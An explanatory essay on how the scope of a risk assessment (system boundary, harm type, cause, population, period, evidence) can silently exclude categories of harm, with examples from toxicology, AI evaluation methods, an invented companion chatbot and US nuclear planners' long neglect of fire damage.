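# How scoping choices in AI risk assessments hide whole categories of harm

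## What the scope of a risk assessment is

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what could go wrong with an activity, product or technology, how likely each problem is and how much damage it would do. Toxicologists assess chemicals this way, engineers assess aircraft and power stations, and AI companies assess new models before release. The scope of an assessment is the systems, harms, causes, people, places and time period that the assessors agree to consider. They settle most of it before they have collected much data.

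If assessors never agreed to look for a harm, they do not estimate its probability or test for it, and nobody designs a safeguard against it. A narrow scope can exclude a whole harm category, such as fraud or accidental release, in which the harms share a mechanism or a kind of victim. The finished report lists the risks the team examined, but readers often cannot tell which others the team dropped and which it never considered. Scope is unusually hard to choose for general-purpose AI because people use the same model for programming, medical questions, companionship and crime.

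### From framing to safeguards

In ordinary speech, "risk assessment" covers six steps. Framing first states what the problem is, and the scope follows from it. Hazard identification lists what could cause harm. Estimation assigns each hazard a likelihood and a severity, judgement compares those estimates with what the organisation will accept, and safeguards reduce the risks that are too high. Names vary, and in *Risk management* (2018), a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "risk assessment" covers only the steps from identification to judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and groups framing and scope under "risk planning".

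Suppose a town finds an industrial solvent in its drinking water and asks toxicologists whether the water damages people's livers. That question is the framing, and it leads to a scope of adults, liver damage and water drunk over many years. The toxicologists look up studies of the liver, estimate a safe dose, compare it with what residents swallow and, if residents swallow too much, recommend filters for kitchen taps. They never consider solvent vapour inhaled in the shower or effects on pregnancy. The planning questions in *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), would catch both omissions. Assessors begin by asking who is at risk (including children and pregnant women), how exposure occurs (including by inhalation) and how long the substance takes to act.

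The arithmetic of a safe dose shows how an early gap survives to the end. Toxicologists find the highest dose at which test animals show no significant harm, the no-observed-adverse-effect level or NOAEL, and divide it by uncertainty factors to get a reference dose for people:

reference dose = NOAEL / uncertainty factors

The usual factors are 10 for differences between animals and humans and another 10 for differences among humans, for a combined factor of 100. Where a substance has several effects, EPA uses the one that appears at the lowest dose, assuming that preventing it prevents every other effect of concern. But laboratories cannot study every possible response, and toxicity research typically covers a limited number.

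Say the town's solvent has a NOAEL of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day for liver damage. Dividing by 100 gives a reference dose of 0.5. Residents take in 0.3, so the toxicologists find no problem and the town buys no filters. If the solvent also harms a fetus at 0.2, the calculation still gives 0.5. EPA allows an extra uncertainty factor where key data are missing, and a further factor of 10 would lower the reference dose to 0.05, which would protect the town, but the toxicologists would first have to notice that the pregnancy studies are missing.

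Guidance on AI has the same dependence. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is part of a voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is now revising it. An organisation identifies the context and the risks in the Map function, and the Measure and Manage functions build on the result. The entries under Measure for safety, security, privacy and fairness all include the phrase "as identified in the map function", so an organisation that follows the wording exactly will measure the risks it identified in Map.

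Both ISO and NIST tell assessors to revise as they learn, so a harm missed at first can still be added later. But something has to prompt the revision, and a check against the original plan may not. One of the review questions in EPA's *Framework for Human Health Risk Assessment* is whether the assessment meets its initial objectives, and a careful answer to a badly chosen question would pass that check. EPA recognizes the danger and quotes a 2009 warning from the National Research Council that without early work on the problem, "risk assessments may be addressing the wrong questions". EPA's planners also pick a team with the expertise that the specific question requires. This saves money and time, but it means that whoever frames the question has largely chosen which professions will list the hazards.

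### The choices that make up a scope

A scope is really several decisions, and different people may make them at different times.

- System boundary. Assessors can test a bare model, or the product around it with its filters and memory, or the product together with its users and the companies that build on it. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, sorted 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking AI against ethical principles. About 57% examined the model and 43% its output, while 25% examined what happens between the user and the output (some measures count more than once).
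- Kind of harm. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms*, drew five types from 172 articles and frameworks: demeaning portrayals of social groups, unfair distribution of resources, worse service for some groups, damage to relations between people, and damage to society at large. A team that counts deaths and injuries has little room for most of these.
- Severity threshold, or how bad an outcome must be before it counts. A team that looks only for events with thousands of deaths will drop a harm that costs each of ten million people a night's sleep.
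- Cause. People misuse systems, systems fail by accident, and several systems that each work as intended can do damage together, as when trading programs react to one another. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios, and that most current assessments examine models in isolation.
- Population and language. An IEEE engineering standard that they cite names pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the people whom self-driving cars affect, well beyond the person in the seat. Language matters for chatbots in particular, since a model that behaves well in English may not in Swahili.
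- Period. EPA separates effects that appear within a day, over weeks or months, and over a large part of a lifetime (at least seven years in humans). A few weeks of testing before release cannot show what a product does to someone over three years.
- Evidence. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), from a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, which is observable, verifiable and definitive, from intangible harm. Assessors who accept only tangible harm narrow the scope without naming a single thing they have left out. Relying on databases of past incidents has a similar effect, because many of those rest on voluntary reports and favour whatever drew public attention.

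A harm reaches the hazard list only if it falls inside all seven limits, so several moderate limits can together exclude many harms. If each limit kept nine in ten of the relevant harms, independently of the others, fewer than half would remain (0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48). Nobody has measured the actual proportion, and the true loss could be smaller because real limits overlap in what they exclude. The calculation only shows that a scope can be narrow even when each choice behind it is reasonable.

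### Exclusions, omissions and low scores

A declared exclusion is a harm category that the assessors name and set aside, with or without a reason. For example, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of reported AI incidents, states that its scale applies to single incidents and so does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement, which lets readers interested in jobs know that they need another source.

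A silent omission is a category left out without acknowledgment. The tracker's history suggests how one could arise. Ten of its thirteen harm categories are based on an earlier CSET taxonomy, and MIT added the other three, including psychological harm. An analyst who used only the first ten would have had no category for a user's mental breakdown, and the totals would have looked complete.

An assessment can also list a harm but give it too little weight. *Risk of What* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) describes this in system safety, the engineering discipline that grew up around nuclear power and aviation. For decades its practitioners counted physical harm to people and property, and later to the environment. They eventually studied mental overload in pilots and simplified cockpit displays in response, but largely because an overloaded pilot reacts more slowly and may crash. Their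 assessments still gave little weight to the strain itself.

Better data or a second opinion can correct a low score, and a reader can dispute a declared exclusion, but a silent omission leaves nothing on the page to dispute. ISO asks organisations to consider "specific inclusions and exclusions" when they plan, and to tell decision makers which exclusions could have influenced the analysis. NIST asks them to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. Both requests help with harms that somebody has already thought of. NIST's request applies to risks from the Map stage, so a team could comply in full without documenting a harm it never mapped.

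### Where common AI tests fix their scope

AI developers rely on a handful of methods, and the scope gets fixed at a different point in each.

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Its designers identify the hazards when they choose the items, perhaps years before a given model exists. A developer who runs the benchmark is already at the estimation step and inherits the designers' scope, including their choice of language.

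Red teaming is a deliberate attempt by people or programs to make a system fail. The organisers set its scope when they decide whom to recruit and when they write the threat model, which states the dangers, causes and circumstances the test will examine. Red teamers with a loose brief can test outside that scope, so red teaming could in principle add new categories to the hazard list. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon and the technology company G42 indicate that red teaming may turn up novel risks, but no company in the review explicitly says it intends to discover new categories of risk.

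The frontier safety frameworks in that review are AI developers' published policies on which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Each policy sets the framing, scope and much of the judgement in advance for every model it covers. The thresholds usually concern capabilities, meaning what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Unlike that limit, which applies to accidents themselves, a capability threshold is a proxy that takes little account of who will use the model or through what product.

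A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its scope depends on its top-level claim, which is set in the framing step. If the claim is that a model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, even strong evidence for it concerns only biological weapons.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is older than any of these and comes from engineering. A team maps a process step by step, lists what can fail at each step and scores each failure, commonly by multiplying ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The map sets the scope of the assessment, so the worksheet has no natural place for a harm that occurs while every part works.

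### One chatbot and three teams

In this invented example, a company plans to sell a chatbot that acts as a friend. The chatbot remembers past conversations, messages users who have been quiet for a day, and runs on a general-purpose model that the company rents from a larger developer. The company asks three teams to list the risks independently.

| Team | Framing | What the list contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
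| Weapons misuse | Could someone use this to cause mass casualties? | Instructions for making pathogens, nerve agents or explosives; role-play that gets round the model's refusals; advice on buying controlled materials |
| Software reliability | Where could the service fail? | Outages; loss of a user's stored conversations after an update; leaks of one user's messages to another; errors in the age check |
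| Clinical psychology | What could months of use do to a vulnerable person? | Dependence and withdrawal from friends; bad replies to talk of suicide; agreement with delusions; encouragement of eating disorders; grief when the character changes |

The weapons team may well conclude that the chatbot adds almost no danger beyond that of the rented model. The team would be right, but a manager who saw only its report would read "low risk". The reliability team runs a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how parts of a system can fail. The analysis does not include a lonely nineteen-year-old who talks to the chatbot for six hours every night, because the memory, the servers and the prompts to return are all working as intended.

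The loss of stored conversations is on two of the lists. The reliability team treats it as a data fault and rates it 2 for severity, 5 for frequency and 4 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to a score of 40. The company acts only on scores above 100, so it does nothing. The psychologists consider users who find that the friend no longer recognises them, and rate the severity at 9, which raises the score to 180, above the company's threshold.

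Some evidence supports the psychologists' entries. Fearnley and colleagues cite a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which early versions of popular text chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts on the subject. They also discuss a study of an automated clinical assistant that took over routine patient calls. The researchers who ran that study warned that clinicians left with only the difficult cases could burn out faster, a harm to people who might not count as users.

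Merging the three lists would help a good deal, but the result would still be incomplete. None of the teams listed the swindler who uses the chatbot to practise romance fraud, or the husband whose secrets a user tells the chatbot. If all three teams worked in English, the merged list wouldn't cover other languages either.

### Why every scope has a limit

No team can assess every risk, and one that tried would have so little time for each that its estimates would not be very useful. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, say they left monitoring, reporting and consultation out of their survey of risk management to keep its scope manageable.

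Fearnley and colleagues want safety engineers to assess psychological harm but not systemic harms such as the erosion of democratic norms. Systemic harms are indirect and slow, and they depend on politics and economics as much as on any product, so engineers' techniques for identifying and estimating risk do not work well on them. Fearnley and colleagues borrow a comparison from the journalist Reed Albergotti, who imagines the US workplace safety regulator also taking charge of discrimination and of retaining laid-off workers. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli worry that the word "safety" in AI has stretched to cover both milder harms and entirely new kinds.

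The objection to open-ended scope is a good one, but it doesn't settle where to draw the line. Physical harm was once the practical limit because it is visible, easy to count and politically uncontroversial. Fearnley and colleagues now find that limit too narrow for AI. EPA's *Guidance on Cumulative Risk Assessment* (1997) described a similar shift, from asking whether one pollutant in one medium causes cancer to assessing many kinds of effects from several pollutants in several media, on ecosystems as well as people. Fearnley and colleagues argue that better mental health data and assessment tools have already made it workable to include psychological harm, though they expect engineers to need clinicians' help to do so.

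## Theories of why assessors miss categories of harm

Every assessment leaves something out because time is limited, but that does not explain which harms go missing or why assessors fail to notice. Risk analysts, historians and sociologists have offered several explanations, most of which point to habits that seem sensible inside the organisation.

### How an omission affects the numbers

A risk analysis answers three questions, according to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario gets a line with a description *s*, a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of lines:

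R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Engineers still learn this definition. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, presents it as more general than the usual "probability times damage".

Analysts can reduce the list of scenarios to one figure, the expected damage, by multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage and adding up the results. Kaplan and Garrick disliked this because it can equate a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. They preferred a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. To build it, analysts sort the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst. Both methods treat a scenario that nobody listed as if its probability were zero.

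Suppose a company's risk assessment for its companion chatbot lists a long outage and a leak of private messages but leaves out user dependence. This example is invented, and it assumes that at most one of the three events happens in a year.

| Scenario | Probability | Damage | Chance of at least this much damage, original list | Same chance with dependence added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
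| Long outage | 50% | $100,000 | 55% | 65% |
| Leaked messages | 5% | $4 million | 5% | 15% |
| Dependence | 10% | $20 million | 0% | 10% |

Expected damage is $250,000 a year for the original list and $2.25 million with the third scenario added. Estimating the outage and the leak more carefully would not have revealed the difference.

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of nuclear accidents, argued that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so any analysis is incomplete and nobody should trust it. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that any analysis is incomplete. But they replied that the risk analysis of whatever people build instead of a reactor will have gaps too, so incompleteness alone is no argument against reactors. That seems right, though the gaps may differ in size. Analysts have probably missed less about a technology with decades of accidents behind it than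 about a new one.

Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a line called "other" to the list of scenarios, for everything the analysts had not thought of. They would estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The evidence is that no such scenario has happened yet, since any that had would have its own line. If analysts start by treating every frequency as equally likely, 1,000 reactor-years without a surprise give an estimate of about one surprise per 1,000 reactor-years. But two years without a surprise from a new product give an estimate of about one every two years, which is of little use.

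The method also relies on someone recognising a surprise when it happens, and dependence could affect many users before anyone records it. Even with a good estimate for "other", a test designer would not know which harms to test for.

### When the assessment itself may be wrong

An expert who puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has really estimated its probability on the condition that the expert's own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula, where X means that the catastrophe occurs and A that the argument is sound:

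P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The first term covers the case where the assessors are right, and the second covers the case where they are wrong. Say they put a risk at 1 in a million, there is a 1% chance that they have missed a category of harm that matters, and the risk is 1% if they have. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The total risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the assessed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, the risk from missing categories. If the assessors cut the assessed risk to 1 in 10 million by working on the listed hazards, the total drops by less than 1%. Halving the chance of a missing category cuts the total roughly in half.

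Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations. Choices about scope are mostly part of the model. For instance, an astronomer who estimates whether an asteroid will hit the Earth has to decide whether to include the Sun and the other planets. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the relevant theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and a fisherman on a Japanese boat died from the fallout.

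The chance that an argument is unsound is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model's estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound because many flaws never lead to a retraction. Journals would seldom retract a paper for omitting a category of harm.

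When a risk estimate is very small, even a tiny chance that the argument behind it is wrong can outweigh the estimate itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody's reasoning is that reliable. If assessors put a risk at 10%, the same small doubt about their argument barely matters.

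Researchers can find an omission in a risk assessment without finding more danger. Physicists had argued that an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the US, was safe because cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in this argument. People can only ever observe a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. When the researchers corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than an influential earlier bound of two in a billion.

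Some readers objected that this reasoning could forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection, Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough imagined disaster outweighs any improbability, and replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Neither answer fully resolves the objection for missing categories, because a harm that nobody has thought of has no mechanism to examine. Assessors can only ask how often similar assessments have missed something.

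Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, and for the Large Hadron Collider they call for an interdisciplinary group. Independence matters a great deal. If two teams each have a 10% chance of missing a category, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it 1% of the time. If the second team has the same training and brief as the first, the figure could stay close to 10%.

### Organisational frames and path dependence

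Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, gives a reason to expect shared errors. In a 2004 book, she argued that US war planners predicted the blast damage from nuclear weapons but not the fire damage because of their organisational frame. An organisational frame is an organisation's settled view of what counts as a problem, how to represent it, which strategies to use and what a solution has to look like.

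*Response to My Critics* (Eden, 2006) argues that an organisation's history and goals lead it to recruit people with particular skills, who then build routines around what they know. If this is right, the organisation's goals partly determine its assessors' discipline, and hiring one psychologist into a weapons team may change little while the goal and the worksheets stay the same.

Eden adds path dependence, the idea that past choices constrain later ones. *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (Hughes, 2006) gives the example of Thomas Edison, who settled on 110 volts almost by chance, a choice Americans still live with. Past choices could constrain a risk team in a similar way. Once the team has data, software and trained staff for one kind of harm, it can easily assess that harm again, while a first attempt at another kind is slow and hard to justify.

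Eden gives an example of how people keep a frame in place. At briefings on the US nuclear war plan, an officer would rush through slides giving the percentage of each type of target that the weapons would destroy. When someone at one briefing asked, "How many people do you kill?", the officer replied that the subject was "counter-military operations" and carried on.

Eden studies which problems an organisation takes up at all. This differs from "framing" in psychology, which concerns how people react to an outcome that somebody has already described. For example, people choose differently depending on whether they hear a survival rate or a death rate.

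Hughes, a historian of technology, finds Eden's account persuasive but offers other explanations. Planners may have found mass fire too horrible to think about, or feared that the public would. Professionals with a scientific education tend to prefer what they can quantify. Hughes also proposes "organisational momentum", in which money, skills and routines build up until an organisation is hard to redirect. Eden replies that she looked for horror and moral repugnance and found neither important. She also saw little sign that politicians guided the detailed calculations, though she allows that research on senior officers might change the picture. She thinks her account and Hughes's idea of momentum describe much the same thing.

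### Experts who assume ideal conditions

Assessors can list the right harm and still leave out the circumstances that cause it. In *Public Perceptions of Risk*, the sociologist Brian Wynne (1983) describes a British dispute over the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. By his account, the government's expert committee on pesticides declared the chemical safe on the assumption that people would use it under the prescribed conditions. The farmworkers' union knew from experience that this was highly unrealistic. In Wynne's view, the conditions of use were central to the risk, but the committee had at first treated them as a minor matter of implementation.

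The formula from Ord and colleagues applies to this case if A means "workers follow the instructions". Suppose the chance of injury on a day's spraying is 1 in 100,000 when workers follow the instructions and 1 in 1,000 when they don't, and that they break the instructions on 30% of days. The overall risk is then about 1 in 3,300, roughly thirty times the risk when the instructions are followed. These numbers are invented, as Wynne gives no injury rates. A toxicologist could measure the risk of spraying as instructed perfectly without learning anything about how often workers break the instructions.

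Wynne sees the same pattern in nuclear engineering. Many people quoted the metallurgist Sir Alan Cottrell as endorsing the safety of a reactor's pressure vessel, but his endorsement depended on extremely rigorous construction and inspection. Anyone who doubted that builders and inspectors could be that rigorous might reasonably have read it as a warning. Wynne argues that scientists are often badly placed to notice when a technical statement contains a prediction about how people will behave, let alone to make a realistic one.

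An alternative explanation is legal. If the law requires a committee to decide whether a product is safe when used as directed, its members may know that people ignore the label and still assess only the directed use. In that case, adding a farmworker to the committee would not change its conclusion, although a different statute might.

### Narrow questions and missing research

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, sorts problems by how well people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. He uses "risk" only for problems where people know both, and "uncertainty" for those where they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. "Ambiguity" means that people disagree about which outcomes matter or how to describe them, and "ignorance" means that they know neither the outcomes nor the probabilities. Stirling argues that institutions push their advisers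 to treat every problem as risk because a single figure makes a decision easier to defend. The advisers then narrow the question until they can answer it with a single figure.

In *Reductionism in EFSA Risk Assessments*, Wynne (2020) makes a related criticism of the European Food Safety Authority. Precision, realism and breadth are marks of good science, but they conflict, and assessors can gain precision by excluding relevant questions in advance. Wynne thinks this choice reflects values, so other assessors could choose differently.

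People can disagree about scope because they differ in how far they trust institutions. At the Windscale Inquiry, into a proposed British plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, the judge in charge limited the question to the risks and benefits of that one plant. Opponents believed that the authorities treated each approval as a step towards the next, so they wanted to assess everything that might follow. The judge dismissed this as emotive. Wynne argues in the earlier paper that both positions were rational, given what each side expected of the institutions. The judge's narrower question had a practical advantage, though, because an inquiry that must assess every possible future plant may never finish.

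Legal categories can narrow a question too. The EU's data protection law and its AI Act define problems in terms of risk, harm and damage. In *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*, Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert (2024) argue that these terms are applied too early. They draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people first sense that something is wrong and only later work out what. For example, a researcher might notice odd patterns in who gets hired before anyone can call them bias. Dewey warned that investigators who fix a framework in advance can overlook what is decisive. Cocito and colleagues base their argument on philosophy and legal texts and do not count any omissions. Preset categories can also help, as the EPA's planning questions would have in the solvent example.

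Sometimes assessors consider the right kind of harm but find no data on it. Sociologists such as David Hess and Scott Frickel use the term "undone science" for research that nobody funds or completes, even though campaigners or affected communities have asked for it. An assessor who requires published evidence then leaves the harm off the list, which makes it harder to win grants to study it. This can happen without anyone overlooking the harm. For example, a company may see no benefit in paying for a study that could hurt its sales.

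### The shared argument, premise by premise

These writers disagree about where the trouble starts, but much of what they describe fits one chain of reasoning:

1. Training directs assessors' attention towards some kinds of harm.
2. Attention determines which harms go on the list.
3. The list determines which tests the assessors run.
4. Good results on those tests make the list look adequate.

If all four hold, the same categories will stay missing from one assessment to the next.

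Training very likely affects what assessors pay attention to, so the first premise is in doubt only about how large the effect is. The second premise is weaker, because assessors may copy their list from a regulation or a competitor, and may leave off harms they know about because a manager or a lawyer told them to. The third premise is close to true by definition, except for open-ended red teaming.

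The fourth premise describes a mistake in reasoning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the chatbot's assessors have missed a serious category, and the chatbot then passes every test for weapons instructions. If those results are unrelated to any missed category, the chance is still 1%, but a thick report of passed tests may well make the reader feel safer. How many readers make this mistake is an empirical question that Eden's and Wynne's arguments don't settle.

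Another objection is that many harms go unchecked long after somebody has noticed them. The European Environment Agency reviewed a set of environmental and health hazards and found that years or decades, and in some cases more than a century, passed between when a problem was identified and when effective action was taken. Broader training for assessors would have done little to shorten those delays. However, a harm can be missing from the official assessment even after a doctor or factory inspector has warned about it, so some of these cases may involve both a failure to assess the harm and a failure to act on it.

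Funding, law, secrecy and training can all produce the same gap in a finished report. An investigator with access to the files and staff could often tell which had caused it.

| Explanation | Likely evidence | What should change the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training or organisational frame | No discussion of the harm, or an early decision that nobody could estimate it | New goals and routines, and staff with other backgrounds who have a say in the scope |
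| Assumption of ideal use | Estimates that apply only if people follow the instructions | Evidence from the people who use the product |
| Undone science | Requests for studies that nobody funded | Money for the studies |
| Law or remit | A written rule that excludes the harm | A new rule |
| Secrecy or commercial interest | Private discussion of a harm that the published report omits | Disclosure requirements or penalties |

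Without tested predictions, it is too easy to blame omissions on assessors' training. After any disaster, a critic can name a profession that was missing from the team, and a theory that explains every omission afterwards may not predict any. Historians also tend to write about the omissions that mattered. If a team's training leads it to drop twenty categories and only one turns out to be harmful, historians will focus on that one, and the team's judgement will look worse than it was. A fair test would be to predict what teams with different training will each miss, and then compare their lists.

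Eden admits that her case lacks a comparison with war planners in other countries. She asked historians about British war planning but did no archival work on it, and retired Russian generals gave her accounts that became less clear when she asked for explanations. If British or Soviet planners with different backgrounds also left out fire, the American frame would be a weaker explanation.

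## Case history: fire and smoke in nuclear war estimates

The American war planners whom Eden studied had good evidence that nuclear weapons start fires. The bomb the US dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT (15 kilotons). It ignited so many fires at once that they merged into a firestorm, or mass fire, which draws in winds of hurricane strength. The firestorm burned for several hours and destroyed 4.5 square miles of the city. According to Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich's *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use* (2015), nobody had predicted the firestorm, and most of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki came from burns.

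US war plans counted only the damage from blast, the wave of pressure and wind that knocks buildings down. Until 1982, scientists who studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war missed the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Estimating the smoke requires estimating the fires first, so leaving fire out of the war plans probably made the cooling easier to miss.

### Precision bombing and its experts

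In *Whole World on Fire*, Eden traces the neglect of fire to the doctrine of precision bombing, which US air officers developed in the 1930s. They wanted to destroy selected factories and other targets that an enemy's war effort depended on, and high explosives suited that aim. Weick (2005), in a review of the book, lists the reasons Eden gives for the officers' preference for precision. Many people opposed bombing civilians, and the scientific management movement had drawn attention to industry. Airmen had also practised coastal defence, where a bomb has to hit a ship, and the army had a long tradition of marksmanship. The British bombed at night and aimed at whole areas, so they soon learned the value of incendiary bombs.

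The US air force also had experience of fire, because American crews had burned down much of Tokyo and many other Japanese cities in 1945. Curtis LeMay, who commanded those raids, later ran Strategic Air Command, the force that would have carried out a nuclear attack. Spinardi (2005), another reviewer of Eden's book, notes that the command's early plans were mainly for levelling cities. But its information about targets came from air force intelligence analysts, who rated each target's hardness solely by its resistance to blast. Commanders who had abandoned precision bombing in practice could therefore still receive estimates designed for it.

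The weapons-effects physicist Harold Brode wrote in a letter to Physics Today (2005) that civil engineers who understood how structures respond to sudden loads played important roles in developing the targeting method, but no comparable experts on fire took part. Brode spent the first few decades of his career on blast, largely because the military emphasised it.

### What the weapons tests measured

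After the war, American survey teams documented the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Brode later reviewed their reports and concluded that the teams had been told to measure blast damage. In several places the surveyors expressed annoyance that fire had made this harder. They still recorded the fire damage in detail, so the planners did have data on it.

The data soon fell out of use. John Lewis, who planned nuclear tests for the Defense Department until 1974, recalls in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that engineers turned to the new weapons tests instead. Most of the structures in those tests were simplified models for checking theory and bore little resemblance to Japanese buildings. The testers also kept heat and blast experiments separate so that one effect would not complicate the measurement of the other. This is sound practice for studying blast, but it meant that engineers could learn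 little from the tests about how blast and heat together burn down a city.

A well-known series of photographs shows blast tearing apart a wooden house at the Nevada test site in March 1953. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) reports that the testers had made the house highly fire-resistant beforehand. The MIT physicist Theodore Postol, quoted in Cunningham's review of *Whole World on Fire*, later mocked the testers for worrying about whether a nail had come out of a wall when everything around them had burned down.

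By then the intelligence analysts had a system of "vulnerability numbers", which expressed how well each type of structure withstood blast and let planners calculate the damage from a given bomb. They had nothing similar for fire. Spinardi describes one significant attempt to study it, which failed to separate line fires from mass fires. A line fire starts in one or a few places and spreads, so its path depends heavily on wind and on what lies ahead of it. A mass fire starts in many places at nearly the same time. The study found no way to predict fire damage, and planners took this to mean that fire was unpredictable.

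Weick calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. Planners judged fire too unpredictable to study and spent the money on other research, so fire damage remained hard to predict.

### Early warnings

Several people noticed the gap. In 1952 analysts at RAND, then the air force's civilian research arm, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles out. Burr also reproduces a 1957 letter from John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, about a Pentagon study that criticised planners for overlooking "bonus" effects. The study had concluded that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted every effect. Morse wrote that the Pentagon had suppressed the study and destroyed all copies.

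The first unified US nuclear war plan, finished in 1960, drew more objections. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and the White House science adviser, told President Eisenhower that the planners had measured damage only by blast and had neglected heat, fire and fallout. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, wrote that "it is certain that there will be many firestorms". Burke had opposed giving the rival air force control of the plan, so he had a motive to criticize it, but his physical argument was the same as Kistiakowsky's.

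The planning staff replied in a secret study in June 1961. It concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur", and cited as evidence its claim that the Nagasaki bomb had not produced one. Eden and Postol argue that it did, and that the city's sloping valley drew the fire upwards like a chimney. The staff had now stated internally that it was excluding fire, but officials who saw only the damage estimates would have had no way to know.

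### The attempt to add fire

Brode began working on fire in the late 1970s. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied weapons effects for the Pentagon, funded the research in the 1980s. His main insight was that a mass fire creates its own winds and so depends much less on the weather than earlier researchers had assumed. Brode and Richard Small argued in 1983 that predictions of fire damage could be as reliable as predictions of blast damage.

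They also made their results usable for the planners by designing the model to extend the existing vulnerability numbers. The model covered fires started by the bomb's heat, by blast (through broken gas lines, for instance) and by flying embers. A 1990 study for the agency estimated that the radius of fire damage was two to five times that of blast damage. Spinardi is more cautious about the model, which relied on physical first principles because the historical evidence was sparse and messy. Its results broadly matched the damage in Japan, but Spinardi thinks its theoretical elegance was a large part of why people found it persuasive.

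Planners had nearly adopted the method when Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research in 1992. Colley doubted that fire was predictable and saw no need to measure it, saying "to my mind, fire is gravy". His reasoning fits Eden's account of an organisation that had already decided what counted as damage. Budget cuts, staff rotation and the fading Soviet threat, all mentioned by Weick, also played a part, and any of them could have ended a research programme in those years.

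### How strong is the case against the planners?

In a review of *Whole World on Fire*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) criticizes the comparison of fire and blast on which much of Eden's argument depends. He points out that the reach of the blast depends strongly on how high the bomb explodes. In an air burst, shock waves reflect off the ground and strengthen the original wave, so planners who want to knock down as much as possible choose a fairly high burst. If an author assumes a low burst, the blast covers less ground and fire looks more important.

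Eden's example is a 300-kiloton bomb that explodes 1,500 feet above the Pentagon and burns 40 to 65 square miles. Zimmerman's review misstated both the yield and the height, for which Zimmerman apologised in the letters pages of Physics Today, but the corrected figures left the objection standing. Two bursts have comparable blast effects when their heights h and yields W satisfy:

h₁ / h₂ = (W₁ / W₂)^(1/3)

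The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,800 feet. Eden's bomb is 20 times as powerful, and the cube root of 20 is about 2.7, so the comparable height is nearly 5,000 feet. Brode replied that 1,500 feet was a reasonable choice for someone who wanted to destroy the Pentagon and its underground floors, though a higher burst might damage more of the city.

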